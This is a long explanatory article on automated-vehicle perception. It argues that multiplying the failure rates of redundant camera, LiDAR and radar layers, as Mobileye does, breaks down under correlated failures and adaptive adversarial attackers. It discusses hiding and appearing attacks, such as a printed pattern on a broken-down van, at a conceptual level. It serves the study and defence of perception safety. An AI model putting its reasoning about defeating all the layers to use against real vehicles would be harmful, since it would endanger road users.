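# Why Stacks of Individually Weak Defenses Fail Against Adaptive Attackers in Vehicle Perception

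## What are the layers in vehicle perception, and who multiplies their failure rates?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. To steer and brake sensibly, the software needs a description of which objects are nearby, where they are and how fast they move. *Perception* is the task of producing that description. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes it as the first of three modules. The second, planning, chooses a path, and the third, control, turns that path into steering and braking commands. Each module treats the previous module's output as correct, so an error in perception can lead to wrong steering or braking.

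Manufacturers rarely rely on one component for accurate perception. A typical vehicle has several kinds of sensor, several neural networks that interpret the data, and software that cross-checks the results. A *layer* is any component that could by itself stop an attack on perception from causing harm. A vehicle's *stack* is its layers and the rule that combines their outputs. Engineers can measure how often each layer fails, and at least one large supplier publicly argues that if every layer fails rarely, multiplying the rates shows that all of them almost never fail together.

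### One obstacle on its way through the stack

Suppose a van has broken down in the lane and an automated car is 80 metres away, approaching at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). With half a second of reaction time and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 43 metres to stop, so some layer has to detect the van within about 1.8 seconds.

The camera records the van as a flat image. A neural network, a program that learns its task from examples, turns the image into a list of detections, each with a box around an object, a label such as "truck" and a confidence score. Cameras are cheap and have high resolution, and the vehicle depends on them for anything that involves colour or text, such as traffic lights and signs. They work poorly in low light, and the software has to infer distance from cues like perspective and motion. The network can fail to output a box for the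 van, which is called a miss or *false negative*, or output a box where nothing stands, which is called a ghost or *false positive*.

LiDAR emits infrared laser pulses and measures their reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. A different network finds objects in the cloud. Because LiDAR measures shape and distance, it could detect a van that the camera network missed because of darkness or a strange paint job. Radar works similarly but uses radio waves, and it measures both distance and speed directly. It keeps working in fog and rain, though its picture is much coarser and large metal plates on the road can produce misleading returns.

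*Sensor fusion* combines these data into one picture of the surroundings, and the fusion method determines how many layers the vehicle has. In early fusion, software projects the LiDAR points onto the camera image and extracts features from the two together, producing a single result with no separate one to check it against. In late fusion, each sensor has its own network, and software matches the finished detections, for instance by checking whether the LiDAR box, projected into the image, overlaps the camera box by more than a set threshold. If the software keeps an object only when both networks report it, a miss by either one removes the van. If one report is enough, the van is lost only when both networks miss it. Multiplying miss rates makes sense only under this second rule.

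After fusion, the tracker links detections from one moment to the next and estimates where each object is heading. It could catch brief lapses in detection. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, asks whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 frames out of 60 has failed. For most purposes it has not, because a tracker can carry the van's last known position across the one empty frame. A tracker helps less if the van is never detected.

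Consistency checks compare the outputs of different components and react when they disagree. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design with a voter that excludes any perception model whose output deviates strongly from the others, and a monitor that raises a safety flag when it finds such a conflict. The design also keeps a separate path without AI as a fallback. BMW sells a system with a related check, the Personal Pilot L3. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it switches to a safe fallback trajectory when the car violates two or more safety constraints, each computed from a single sensor channel. If the camera channel missed a van, the switch would still happen as long as the LiDAR and radar channels both registered that the car was too close. This switch would not happen if only one channel registered it.

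Emergency braking is the last layer. It needs only a reliable signal that something solid is ahead and that the gap is closing too fast, not an understanding of the whole scene. In principle, it could compensate for any earlier mistake. How much protection it adds depends on where its signal comes from, because a braking function that uses the same camera and network as the earlier layers fails on the same inputs.

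### The terms of attack and defense

So far, the system has missed the van by accident. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong output, often with a change that a person would overlook or take for dirt or decoration. The standard driving example is a stop sign with a few stickers that make a sign-reading network output "speed limit". On the broken-down van, a printed pattern on the rear doors might keep the camera network from reporting a box. Researchers call this a hiding attack. In an appearing attack, the attacker tries to create a ghost that makes the car brake for nothing.

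An attacker does not have to touch anything visible. Khan and colleagues distinguish attacks through physical objects from attacks on the sensors themselves, such as aiming a laser at a LiDAR or forging radio signals. The attack alters what goes into the sensors in 41 of the 48 studies they surveyed and targets the fusion step in only six.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the detector. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the detector's full design, including its learned parameters, and can calculate which change to the pattern on the van lowers the detection score fastest. With *black-box* access, the attacker has none of that and can at best try patterns and watch what the car does, or build a pattern against another detector and hope it also works on the car's. If it does, this is called *transfer*. With gray-box access, the attacker has partial knowledge and might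 know the type of network in the car but not its parameters.

The most important distinction for a stack is whether the attacker plans for its defenses, because a stack that does very well against an attacker who ignores them can do badly against one who doesn't. A *static attacker* reuses an attack designed without the defenses in mind. Someone who downloads a pattern that works on camera detectors and tapes it to the van, ignoring the LiDAR, is a static attacker, even if the pattern's designer had white-box access to the camera network. An *adaptive attacker* knows that the car also has LiDAR, a tracker and a consistency check, and designs the obstacle around all of them.

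Any number from an attack experiment therefore needs a *threat model*, the stated limits on what the attacker knows, can access, can change and can spend. For the van, the threat model could be that the attacker owns a car of the same make and may study it for a month, may attach one printed sheet of up to a square metre, cannot touch the victim's car, and has 500 euros. The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the attack achieves its goal under those limits. If test cars approach the van 200 times and the stack registers it too late to stop in 130 of them, the rate is 65%. The goal must also be stated, because a pattern that removes the camera's box from nine frames in ten but never causes a late stop has a success rate of 90% if the goal is to remove the box from a frame and zero if the goal is to cause a late stop.

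### Mobileye's multiplication

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance and automated-driving systems to carmakers, has argued the most openly for multiplying failure rates. It divides perception into a camera-only subsystem and a subsystem that uses radar and LiDAR. Each has to detect everything relevant and build its own full model of the surroundings. In AnandTech's *An Exclusive Interview with Mobileye CEO Prof. Amnon Shashua*, Shashua described them as parallel streams "which do not talk to each other". The company ran a separate fleet with each subsystem to test that it could drive alone, according to Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020).

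On its safety methodology page, Mobileye writes that this division increases the "independence" (the company's quotation marks) of the subsystems, in the sense that the probability of overlooking a critical object "is the product of missing the object in each subsystem separately". It says the division makes the design more robust and allows offline validation of critical functions "at a much lower MTBF goal" (mean time between failures) for each subsystem. But Mobileye equates the probability with the product, when more independence only brings it closer to the product.

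Shashua made the same point with phones in Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*. He imagines carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, and says the probability that both crash at the same moment is, in all likelihood, "the product of the probabilities that each device crashes on its own".

Multiplying failure rates is appealing because it implies that adding a second detector of the same quality can greatly reduce misses, without the need to build a better one. For example, if two layers each miss 1 critical object in 10,000, and if multiplying their miss rates is valid, both will miss the same object only once in 100 million.

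The reduction in testing is just as large. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculate how many failure-free trials are needed to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a given limit. The number is about three divided by the limit, which is 30,000 trials for a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 300 million for 1 in 100 million. Starting from German road deaths in 2019, they estimate that directly proving a whole vehicle's perception is better than a human's would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames, which would cost more than a trillion euros to label. Under their most favourable assumptions, using two independent subsystems would cut test driving by a factor of roughly 28,700. They stress that this works only if the subsystems fail independently, which the neural networks in their own small experiments did not.

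Mobileye bases its target failure rate on the size of a robotaxi fleet. Shashua puts human drivers at one injury accident per 50,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis driving five hours a day covers half a million hours daily, so a system ten times better than a human would still have an accident every day. He wants a thousandfold improvement, or 50 million hours between failures. If their failure rates are multiplied, two subsystems that each average about 7,100 hours between failures would be enough. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* says each subsystem can be validated with tens of thousands of hours of data, while a system that fuses its sensors early would need hundreds of millions, and it shows the two subsystems with a multiplication sign between them.

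Weast, writing for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, calculates that a camera subsystem with 10,000 hours between failures and a radar-LiDAR subsystem with the same rate would together have 100 million hours between failures, and that a fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate the 10,000-hour figure in a few months. Multiplying hours by hours treats each hour of driving as one trial. If a trial lasts one second instead, the calculated time between failures of the combined system is 3,600 times longer, which suggests that nobody should rely too heavily on the exact figure even when the assumption of independence is sound.

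Mobileye's 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, is both the oldest and the most careful version. It assumes that the rate at which two subsystems fail together is at most *c* times the product of their separate failure rates, which is weaker than assuming full independence. The actual ratio of the joint rate to the product is the *dependence factor*. The product is exact when this factor is 1 and too optimistic when it is above 1. The paper also accounts for ghosts, because braking hard for nothing is dangerous when another car follows closely. If either of two subsystems can trigger the brakes, their miss rates multiply but their ghost rates add up. The paper therefore uses a majority vote among three subsystems, which gives a wrong verdict only if at least two are wrong in the same way. Each of the three possible pairs fails together with probability at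 most *cp*², where *p* is the largest failure rate of any one subsystem. The resulting bound is 3*cp*² for misses, 3*cp*² for ghosts, and 6*cp*² in total.

The goal is one safety-critical mistake per billion hours, and the paper concludes that about 100,000 test examples for each subsystem would be enough, instead of a billion. With *p* at 1 in 100,000, the bound is below one in a billion if *c* is no larger than about 1.7. If *c* were 100, the same test results would support a guarantee sixty times weaker than the goal. The paper argues from physics that *c* is small, but gives no measurements. Radar works in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and LiDAR, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and LiDAR detect objects that aren't there, so the two would not make the same error.

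Mobileye still uses this idea. Its 2024 slides, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* (Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz), state that if each sensor type errs with a small probability ε and the errors are independent, a majority vote errs with a probability on the order of ε². The slides extend the result to questions with more than two answers, such as where the lane runs, by having one system propose an answer, a second (the "guardian") judge whether it is valid, and a third supply a fallback if it is not. The company does not rest its whole safety case on such figures, and *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) calls a high mean time between failures (MTBF) critical but not sufficient. The question is also becoming less theoretical, since Mobileye plans to run its own robotaxi service in a US city from 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye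 to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*).

The causes of failure that Mobileye and Intel discuss are all accidental: fog, mud on a lens, metal on the road and software glitches. Mobileye does not offer the multiplied failure rate as a promise about attacks, and it would be unfair to read it as one. But the same subsystems are also the layers that stand between an attacker and a crash, and a reader who has seen "1 in 100 million" will find it hard not to apply that number to attacks. An attacker who wants the car to hit the van has every reason to look for the rare object that both subsystems miss and put it on the road. What would have to be true, and what would someone have to test, for the multiplied rate to hold against an attacker?

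## When is it correct to multiply failure probabilities if nobody is attacking?

Even when nobody is trying to fool the car and it meets only ordinary traffic and weather, the probability that two components both fail equals the product of their failure rates only if the failures are statistically independent, which is often not true of separately built components.

Take a camera layer and a LiDAR layer, and ask how often both miss the same object. This equation always holds:

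P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(LiDAR misses, given that the camera missed)

The last term is the *conditional failure rate*. A third layer adds a third factor, its failure rate in trials where the camera and the LiDAR have both failed. This is the chain rule of probability, and it requires no assumptions about the layers. Multiplying the per-layer rates replaces the LiDAR's conditional rate with its ordinary one. That is correct exactly when the two rates are equal, meaning the LiDAR is just as likely to miss whether or not the camera has missed. Statisticians call this *independence*. Two systems with separate hardware, code and engineers can still lack it if they tend to fail at the same times.

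Without independence, the per-layer miss rates only set limits on the joint rate, called the *Fréchet bounds*. Two layers cannot fail together more often than the better one fails, so if each misses 1% of objects, the joint rate can be anywhere from zero to 1%. The product is 0.01%, so the dependence factor *c*, which is the joint rate divided by the product, can be anything from 0 to 100. The product can be wrong by a larger factor when the layers are better, and *c* can be as high as 10,000 for two layers that each miss 1 object in 10,000.

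The gap between the joint rate and the product is the *covariance* of the failures: the joint rate equals the product plus the covariance. If both layers have the same failure rate *p*, the covariance is ρ*p*(1 − *p*), where ρ is the correlation between their failures, and dividing by *p*² gives

*c* = 1 + ρ(1 − *p*)/*p*, or roughly 1 + ρ/*p*.

Even a correlation of 0.01 between two layers' misses, negligible in most fields, can make the joint miss rate much higher than the product of their individual rates. If each layer misses 1% of objects, the joint rate is double the product, and if each misses 1 in 10,000, it is about 100 times the product.

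With three layers, checking that every pair fails independently is not enough to justify multiplying all three miss rates. If each layer has a 1% miss rate and every pair is independent, but the third layer fails whenever the other two both fail, then all three fail together in 0.01% of trials. That is a hundred times the 0.0001% that multiplying gives.

### Scenes that are hard for every layer

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why programs can fail together even when the teams that wrote them share no code and never talk. Engineers still use this explanation. The paper was written for NASA about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs.

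Their model gives each input a difficulty, θ. Of all the programs that programmers might write to the specification, θ is the share that fail on that input. Two programs drawn at random fail independently on any one input, each with probability θ, so both fail with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the failure rate of a single program, *p*, is the mean of θ, and the joint failure rate is the mean of θ². The mean of a square exceeds the square of the mean by the variance, so the joint failure rate is *p*² plus the variance of θ.

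A variance is never negative, and it is zero only when every input is equally hard. For programs drawn from the same pool the product is therefore exact, on average, only if no input is harder than any other, and it is too optimistic in every other case. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications. (The result is about averages over many draws. A particular pair can be lucky and fail on entirely different inputs.)

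The same effect can occur in a car. Suppose two layers each miss 0.1% of objects in 90% of scenes. The other 10% of scenes are hard, say because of heavy rain, and there each layer misses 9.1%. Each layer's average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1%, which is 1%. Within each kind of scene the layers fail independently, so the joint rate is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091², or about 0.083%. The product of the averages is 0.01%, so *c* is 8.3. Almost all the joint misses happen in hard scenes. If one layer misses an object, there is a 91% chance that the scene is hard, and the other layer's miss rate rises from 1% to 8.3%. The correlation between the two layers' misses is only 0.07. With a third layer of the same kind, the joint rate would be 75 times the product.

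Failure probabilities can be multiplied within groups of equally difficult scenes and then averaged across the groups, but only if the groups capture everything that makes a scene hard. Gottschalk and colleagues tried something similar with pairs of image classifiers, sorting the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were about them. The failures stayed correlated in every group. The correlation was around 0.25 or higher in the most uncertain group and close to 1 in the most confident groups.

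The example also shows that *c* depends on the mix of scenes as much as on the layers. Where it always rains heavily, each layer misses 9.1% of objects and the product is exact, yet the joint miss rate is ten times higher than before, so a *c* of 1 does not by itself mean that a stack is safe.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much adding more versions would help. They had no data on difficulty, so they assumed a distribution they found reasonable: on about 99% of inputs no program fails, and on the hardest inputs at most a tenth of programs fail. The average program then fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs reduces the failure rate by a factor of roughly 100, compared with more than 100,000 if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas five would be enough under independence. On any input that more than half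 of all programmers would get wrong, adding versions makes the vote more likely to fail.

### Different designs can beat the product

All of this assumes that the versions come from the same pool. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions that teams build by deliberately different methods, and showed that this lowers the probability of simultaneous failure. Each input has a separate difficulty for each method, and the covariance between the two difficulties replaces the variance in the formula. If the covariance is zero, multiplying the failure probabilities is correct. If it is negative, because the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two versions fail together less often than the product predicts.

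Take the two layers from the example again, each with its own hard 10% of scenes and an average miss rate of 1%. Everything depends on how far the hard scenes overlap:

| Scenes that are hard for both layers | Joint miss rate | Dependence factor *c* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (the same scenes) | 0.083% | 8.3 |
| 5% | 0.042% | 4.2 |
| 1% (the overlap expected by chance) | 0.010% | 1.0 |
| None | 0.0019% | 0.19 |

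This is the best argument for combining a camera with radar or LiDAR instead of adding a second camera. Darkness is hard for a camera but doesn't affect a laser, which supplies its own light. But the benefit depends on how much the conditions that are hard for each sensor overlap, and somebody has to know that. For some systems that need only one working version, Littlewood and Miller derived the best way to distribute different methods among the versions. For a two-out-of-three vote, the rule in Mobileye's 2017 paper, every simple result they found depended on conditions that nobody can check in practice.

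### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known experiment on independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. All 27 worked from the same carefully debugged specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

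Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, those rates would produce about 126 inputs on which two or more programs failed. There were actually 1,255, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

Joint failure counts varied widely between pairs. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. The product predicts 0.3 joint failures, so *c* for this pair is over 1,000, which is as high as the Fréchet bounds allow. If these had been two layers in a car, program 20 would have caught none of program 8's failures. Programs 6 and 22, however, failed together 15 times, where the product predicts 11. Multiplying was nearly right for some pairs and useless for others, even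 though all the programs came from the same specification and the same kind of programmer, and nobody could have told which pairs were which from the individual failure rates.

Some of the shared mistakes were misunderstandings. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which is the assumption behind Eckhardt and Lee's model.

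Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected to the result, saying that the students' programming process was casual and 200 acceptance tests were too few. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and the critics pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a test of independence must check whether programs fail on the same inputs, not count identical faults. In their own data, faults that looked unrelated had often caused failures on the same inputs. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs. It used a development method close to UCLA's, Kelly was in the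 group that ran it, and its results were also inconsistent with independent failures.

This is one side's account of a bitter argument, but the NASA result is hard to dismiss as sloppy classroom programming. Knight and Leveson claimed less than people often attribute to them. They said that their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still be worth doing. Their own figures support the second point. A single program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, while a majority vote of three failed on about 4 in 100,000, an improvement of more than tenfold. If failures were independent, the individual failure counts would imply a much lower rate for the vote, about 1 in a million. New data may come soon, because language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program and people have started experimenting again, according to Shape of Code's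 *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

### Do automotive sensors fail independently?

A LiDAR and a camera differ far more than two students' Pascal programs do, so the 1986 result doesn't establish whether a car's sensors fail independently. Direct measurements would, but they are scarce. Berk et al. (2018), an overview of how to demonstrate the reliability of a vehicle's perception, lists the dependence between errors of different sensor technologies as a problem nobody has fully solved.

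Gottschalk and colleagues measured failure correlations on toy images. Two networks that read handwritten letters had a failure correlation of 0.71. Giving them different architectures changed almost nothing, while training them on separate data lowered the correlation to 0.58. At the networks' error rate of about 10%, a correlation of 0.58 gives a *c* of about 6. The nearest thing to a second sensor in these experiments was a set of networks that each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, which lowered the correlation to about 0.25. Different inputs helped more than different networks did, which fits Littlewood and Miller. How far the correlation would fall with a real camera and a real radar is unknown.

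In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) calculated the error rate of a system that takes a majority vote of three identical sensors, each making one dangerous error per 10 million hours. If the sensors' errors were independent, the system would make about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ dangerous errors per hour. With a correlation of 0.00001 between them, the rate would be about 3 × 10⁻¹², seven million times higher. The factor is so large partly because they treated each twentieth of a second as a separate trial, which makes the probability of an error in each trial tiny. With one-hour trials, the factor would be about 100, so a correlation too small to notice would still account for almost all of the system's error rate.

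They also calculated how much test driving it would take to show, with 95% probability, that the whole system makes less than one error per 10 million hours. If the sensors are independent, 40 hours are enough. A correlation of 1 in 10,000 raises that to 5,900 hours, and full dependence raises it to 19 million. They name strong gusts of rain and objects that reflect poorly as possible shared causes.

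Reliability engineers account for shared causes with a *beta factor*. They assume that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from something that disables both channels at once, such as a common power supply, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each channel fails with probability *p*, the joint rate is β*p* plus a term in *p*², and for good components the first term makes up nearly all of the total. With β at 1% and *p* at 1 in 10,000, both channels fail together about once in a million trials, 100 times the rate for fully independent channels. Gottschalk and colleagues use a formula of the same form, ρ*p* + *p*², for two correlated networks. They calculate that even with a correlation of 0.01, redundancy would cut the required test data by a factor of at most 100, compared with 28,700 for independent subsystems.

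### How much dependence the Mobileye argument can absorb

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* requires only that the joint failure rate of each pair of subsystems be at most *c* times the product of their individual failure rates, which is a weaker condition than full independence. There is no lower limit, because failing together less often than chance does no harm. Checking every pair is enough for the paper's majority vote among three subsystems, because all three can fail together only when each pair does.

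This condition is less strict than it looks. The bound on the vote's total error rate is 6*cp*², and the target is one in a billion. If *c* is 1, each subsystem can fail at most about once in 77,000 trials, which takes about 230,000 failure-free trials to show with 95% confidence. If *c* is 100, it takes 2.3 million trials, because the requirement grows only with the square root of *c*. Testing the whole system directly would take 3 billion. The paper's figure, on the order of 100,000 examples instead of a billion, fits a *c* near 1, but a company that could justify a *c* of 100 would still need less than 0.1% as many trials for each subsystem as for a direct test.

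The weak point is the assumption that *c* stays constant as the subsystems improve. If a fixed share of each subsystem's failures has a common cause, as the beta factor assumes, *c* grows as *p* shrinks. In the rain example, suppose engineers eliminate every miss in the easy 90% of scenes. Each layer improves from 1% to 0.91%, the joint rate hardly changes, and *c* rises from 8.3 to 10. There is some reason to expect this in practice. About half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment involved two or more programs, and one explanation they offered is that debugging removes the unique faults and leaves the common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats the same possibility as a trade-off, in which testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

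When *p* is 1 in 100,000, *c* stays below 1.7 only if the correlation is below about 7 in a million. If the correlation were 0.01, each subsystem would have to fail no more than once in 60 million trials, and showing that would take about 180 million failure-free trials per subsystem. The saving over direct testing for each subsystem would shrink from a factor of about 13,000, when *c* is 1, to about 17.

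The physical argument in the 2017 paper is in effect that the difficulties of different sensors have almost no covariance. That is plausible for radar and cameras, but less convincing for cameras and LiDAR, which both depend on light passing through the air and bouncing off the object. The paper's claim that fog makes one miss objects and the other detect objects that aren't there describes a tendency at best. Nobody can infer a correlation of a few in a million from the physics, and measuring one is also hard. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high reliability. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

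## What changes when an attacker optimizes against all the layers?

A failure rate is an average over the inputs in a test, so a scene that defeats every layer barely affects it if the scene appears only once in 100 million trials. However rarely such a scene occurs by chance, an attacker can exploit it if it is possible and they have the resources to build it.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that probabilities made for earthquakes and machine faults mislead when the hazard is a person who can investigate the options before acting. In their example, an attacker has two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with 60%. An attacker who has to choose blind takes B and succeeds 60% of the time. One who can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, succeeds 72% of the time, although neither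 plan has improved. Brown and Cox also describe a patient attacker, who waits until the odds pass some threshold. For the broken-down van, this could mean waiting for a wet evening. How often such attacks succeed depends on the attacker's patience, which the defender's formula leaves out.

### Where the failure sets overlap

Every layer has a *failure set*, which is all the inputs on which it fails. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to a single image classifier. Random testing measures how often a disturbed image lands in the failure set, but an attacker cares about the distance from the original image to the nearest point in the set.

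If one working layer is enough to protect the car, the attacker needs a single input that makes every layer fail. Such an input exists if the sets of inputs that defeat each layer all overlap within the attacker's budget, even if the overlap is small and random inputs rarely land there.

Independence between layers doesn't help the defender against this attacker. If two layers fail independently and each fails sometimes, their joint failure rate is the product of two positive numbers, so some inputs must defeat both layers. Independence leaves open only how far those inputs are from the one the attacker starts with.

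### A stack whose product is exact

A two-layer example shows the effect. Let *x*₁ be the disturbance to the camera's view of the van and *x*₂ the disturbance to the LiDAR's view, both in arbitrary units, with zero meaning no disturbance. The camera layer fails when *x*₁ is at least 1, and the LiDAR layer fails when *x*₂ is at least 1.

Ordinary conditions add independent Gaussian noise (random values that follow a bell curve) to each number, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.43. The noise reaches 1, about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, 1% of the time. Each layer therefore fails in 1% of trials. Both fail in 0.01%, the product of their failure rates, so the dependence factor *c* is exactly 1. Ten million trials would produce about a thousand joint failures.

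The attacker chooses the disturbance instead of waiting for a random one. A push of length 1, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), defeats the camera layer. Defeating both layers takes a push from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which has length √2, or about 1.41. Adding the LiDAR layer makes total failure from noise a hundred times rarer, but it lengthens the push the attacker needs by only 41%.

With ten such layers, each with its own number, noise defeats the whole stack once in 10²⁰ trials. A computer running a million random trials per second would take about three million years, on average, to produce one success. The attacker needs a push of length √10, or about 3.16, to defeat all ten layers. As layers are added, the chance that noise defeats them all shrinks exponentially, while the length of the push grows only with the square root of the number of layers.

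How fast the required budget grows depends on how it is measured. Many experiments on images limit the largest change to any single number. By that measure, defeating ten layers takes no larger a budget than defeating one, because each number still changes by only 1. If the budget is money and each layer takes a separate device to defeat, ten layers cost ten times as much as one, which is still far less than a hundredfold increase per layer.

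*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) illustrates the same range with the 13 root servers of the internet's naming system. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server needs about 13 times the effort. If all the servers share a defect that opens a back door, an attacker who has broken into one can break into the other twelve with almost no extra effort.

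### How close the nearest failure is

For a single layer with a straight-edged failure set, like the ones in the example, the failure rate under noise fixes the distance to the nearest failure. Ford and colleagues write it as

distance = −σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* is the failure rate, and −Φ⁻¹(*p*) is how many standard deviations out one has to go before only a share *p* of the bell curve remains. With σ at 0.43, a failure rate of 1% puts the nearest failure at a distance of 1.0. A rate of 0.01% puts it at 1.6 and a rate of one in a billion at 2.6. Engineers who made a layer ten million times more reliable against noise would have moved its nearest failure only 2.6 times farther away. The two-layer stack does slightly worse than a single layer with the same measured rate of 0.01%, since its nearest joint failure is at 1.41 instead of 1.6.

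Real failure sets don't have straight edges, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on neural networks. In a small image of 3,072 numbers, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves the image a distance of 5.54. If the network gets 1% of such noisy images wrong, the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.23, more than twenty times closer. For most of the images they tested, the distance to an error was close to the prediction. The largest differences were in networks trained on attacked images, where errors were farther away than predicted. In one case, noise of typical length 31.4 made a network mistake a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. A directed search found an image that the network labeled a miniature poodle at a distance of 0.189, and one with a different wrong label at 0.024.

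Ford and colleagues also draw on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that applies to failure sets of any shape. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ lands in a set with probability *p* (below one half), at least half of all noisy inputs lie within −σΦ⁻¹(*p*) of that set. The researchers apply the theorem to the errors of one classifier, but it also holds for the overlap of several layers' failure sets. If all the layers in a stack fail together once in 100 million trials under noise with a standard deviation of 0.43, at least half of the noisy inputs lie within about 2.4 of a joint failure, however differently the layers work.

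This does not prove that an easy joint attack exists against a real vehicle. Road scenes are not Gaussian noise, the theorem covers typical noisy inputs but not the clean starting point, and an attacker with a printed sheet cannot shift the sensor data in every direction. But a defender who claims that joint attacks are infeasible has to base the argument on those limits, because a low joint failure rate under noise doesn't imply that they are.

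### Layers that fail in the same or opposite directions

In the example, each layer had its own number, so an attack on the camera did not affect the LiDAR. In general, a change that helps defeat one layer can make another easier or harder to defeat. Suppose each failure set still has a straight edge at distance 1, and let φ be the angle between the shortest push that defeats one layer and the shortest push that defeats the other. The shortest push that defeats both has length 1/cos(φ/2), and the correlation between the two disturbances under noise is cos φ.

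| Angle between the two pushes | Length of the joint push | Joint failure rate under noise | Dependence factor *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° (same direction) | 1.00 | 1% | 100 |
| 60° | 1.15 | 0.13% | 13 |
| 90° (the worked example) | 1.41 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 120° | 2.00 | 0.000015% | 0.0015 |
| 180° (opposite directions) | no joint attack | 0 | 0 |

At 0°, the second layer doesn't make the attack any harder. This would happen if two camera networks were fooled by the same printed pattern. At 180°, the attacker can't defeat both layers with any budget. For example, if one network misses a van only when its doors look too bright and the other only when they look too dark, no uniform coat of paint can fool both.

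An attacker with a budget of 2 can defeat the 120° stack every time, even though a million random trials would most likely show no joint failure, just as they would at 180°. On random inputs, the 120° layers fail together hundreds of times less often than the product of their individual failure rates would suggest, which is the outcome Littlewood and Miller hoped for from deliberately different designs.

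Opposition also has to hold throughout both failure sets, and one pair of opposing directions is little evidence that it does. The van's doors, for example, can be too bright in one corner and too dark in another. An attacker can change thousands or millions of pixel values in an image, which allows many ways around a conflict.

Partial conflict still has some value. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a system that flags attacked images using two different scores. When the system used only one score and the attack targeted it, the system withstood the attack on about 17% of images. When it used both scores and the attack targeted both, that share rose to 33.7%, about double, but the attack still succeeded on the other two thirds.

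### The product that survives

In the Gaussian example, an input either always defeats a layer or never does. Real attacks are less reliable because the light, the car's position and the sensor noise vary between approaches. A pattern might make the camera miss the van on 40% of approaches.

Littlewood and Strigini analyze this situation for two systems that monitor a network for intruders. System A misses a specific attack *x* with probability θ_A(*x*), and system B misses it with probability θ_B(*x*). Littlewood and Strigini assume that the two systems miss any given attack independently, so both miss *x* with probability θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*). Averaged over all attacks, the joint miss rate is the product of the two average miss rates plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B. Littlewood and Miller found the same formula for software, with inputs in place of attacks.

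The average depends on how common each attack is, though, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the mix of attacks is under the attackers' control. An attacker who knows the layers gives all the weight to whichever attack has the highest θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*). Whatever attack that is, θ_A(*x*) can't be higher than the worst miss rate that any attack achieves against A, and the same goes for B. Therefore:

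best joint attack's success rate ≤ (A's worst-case miss rate) × (B's worst-case miss rate)

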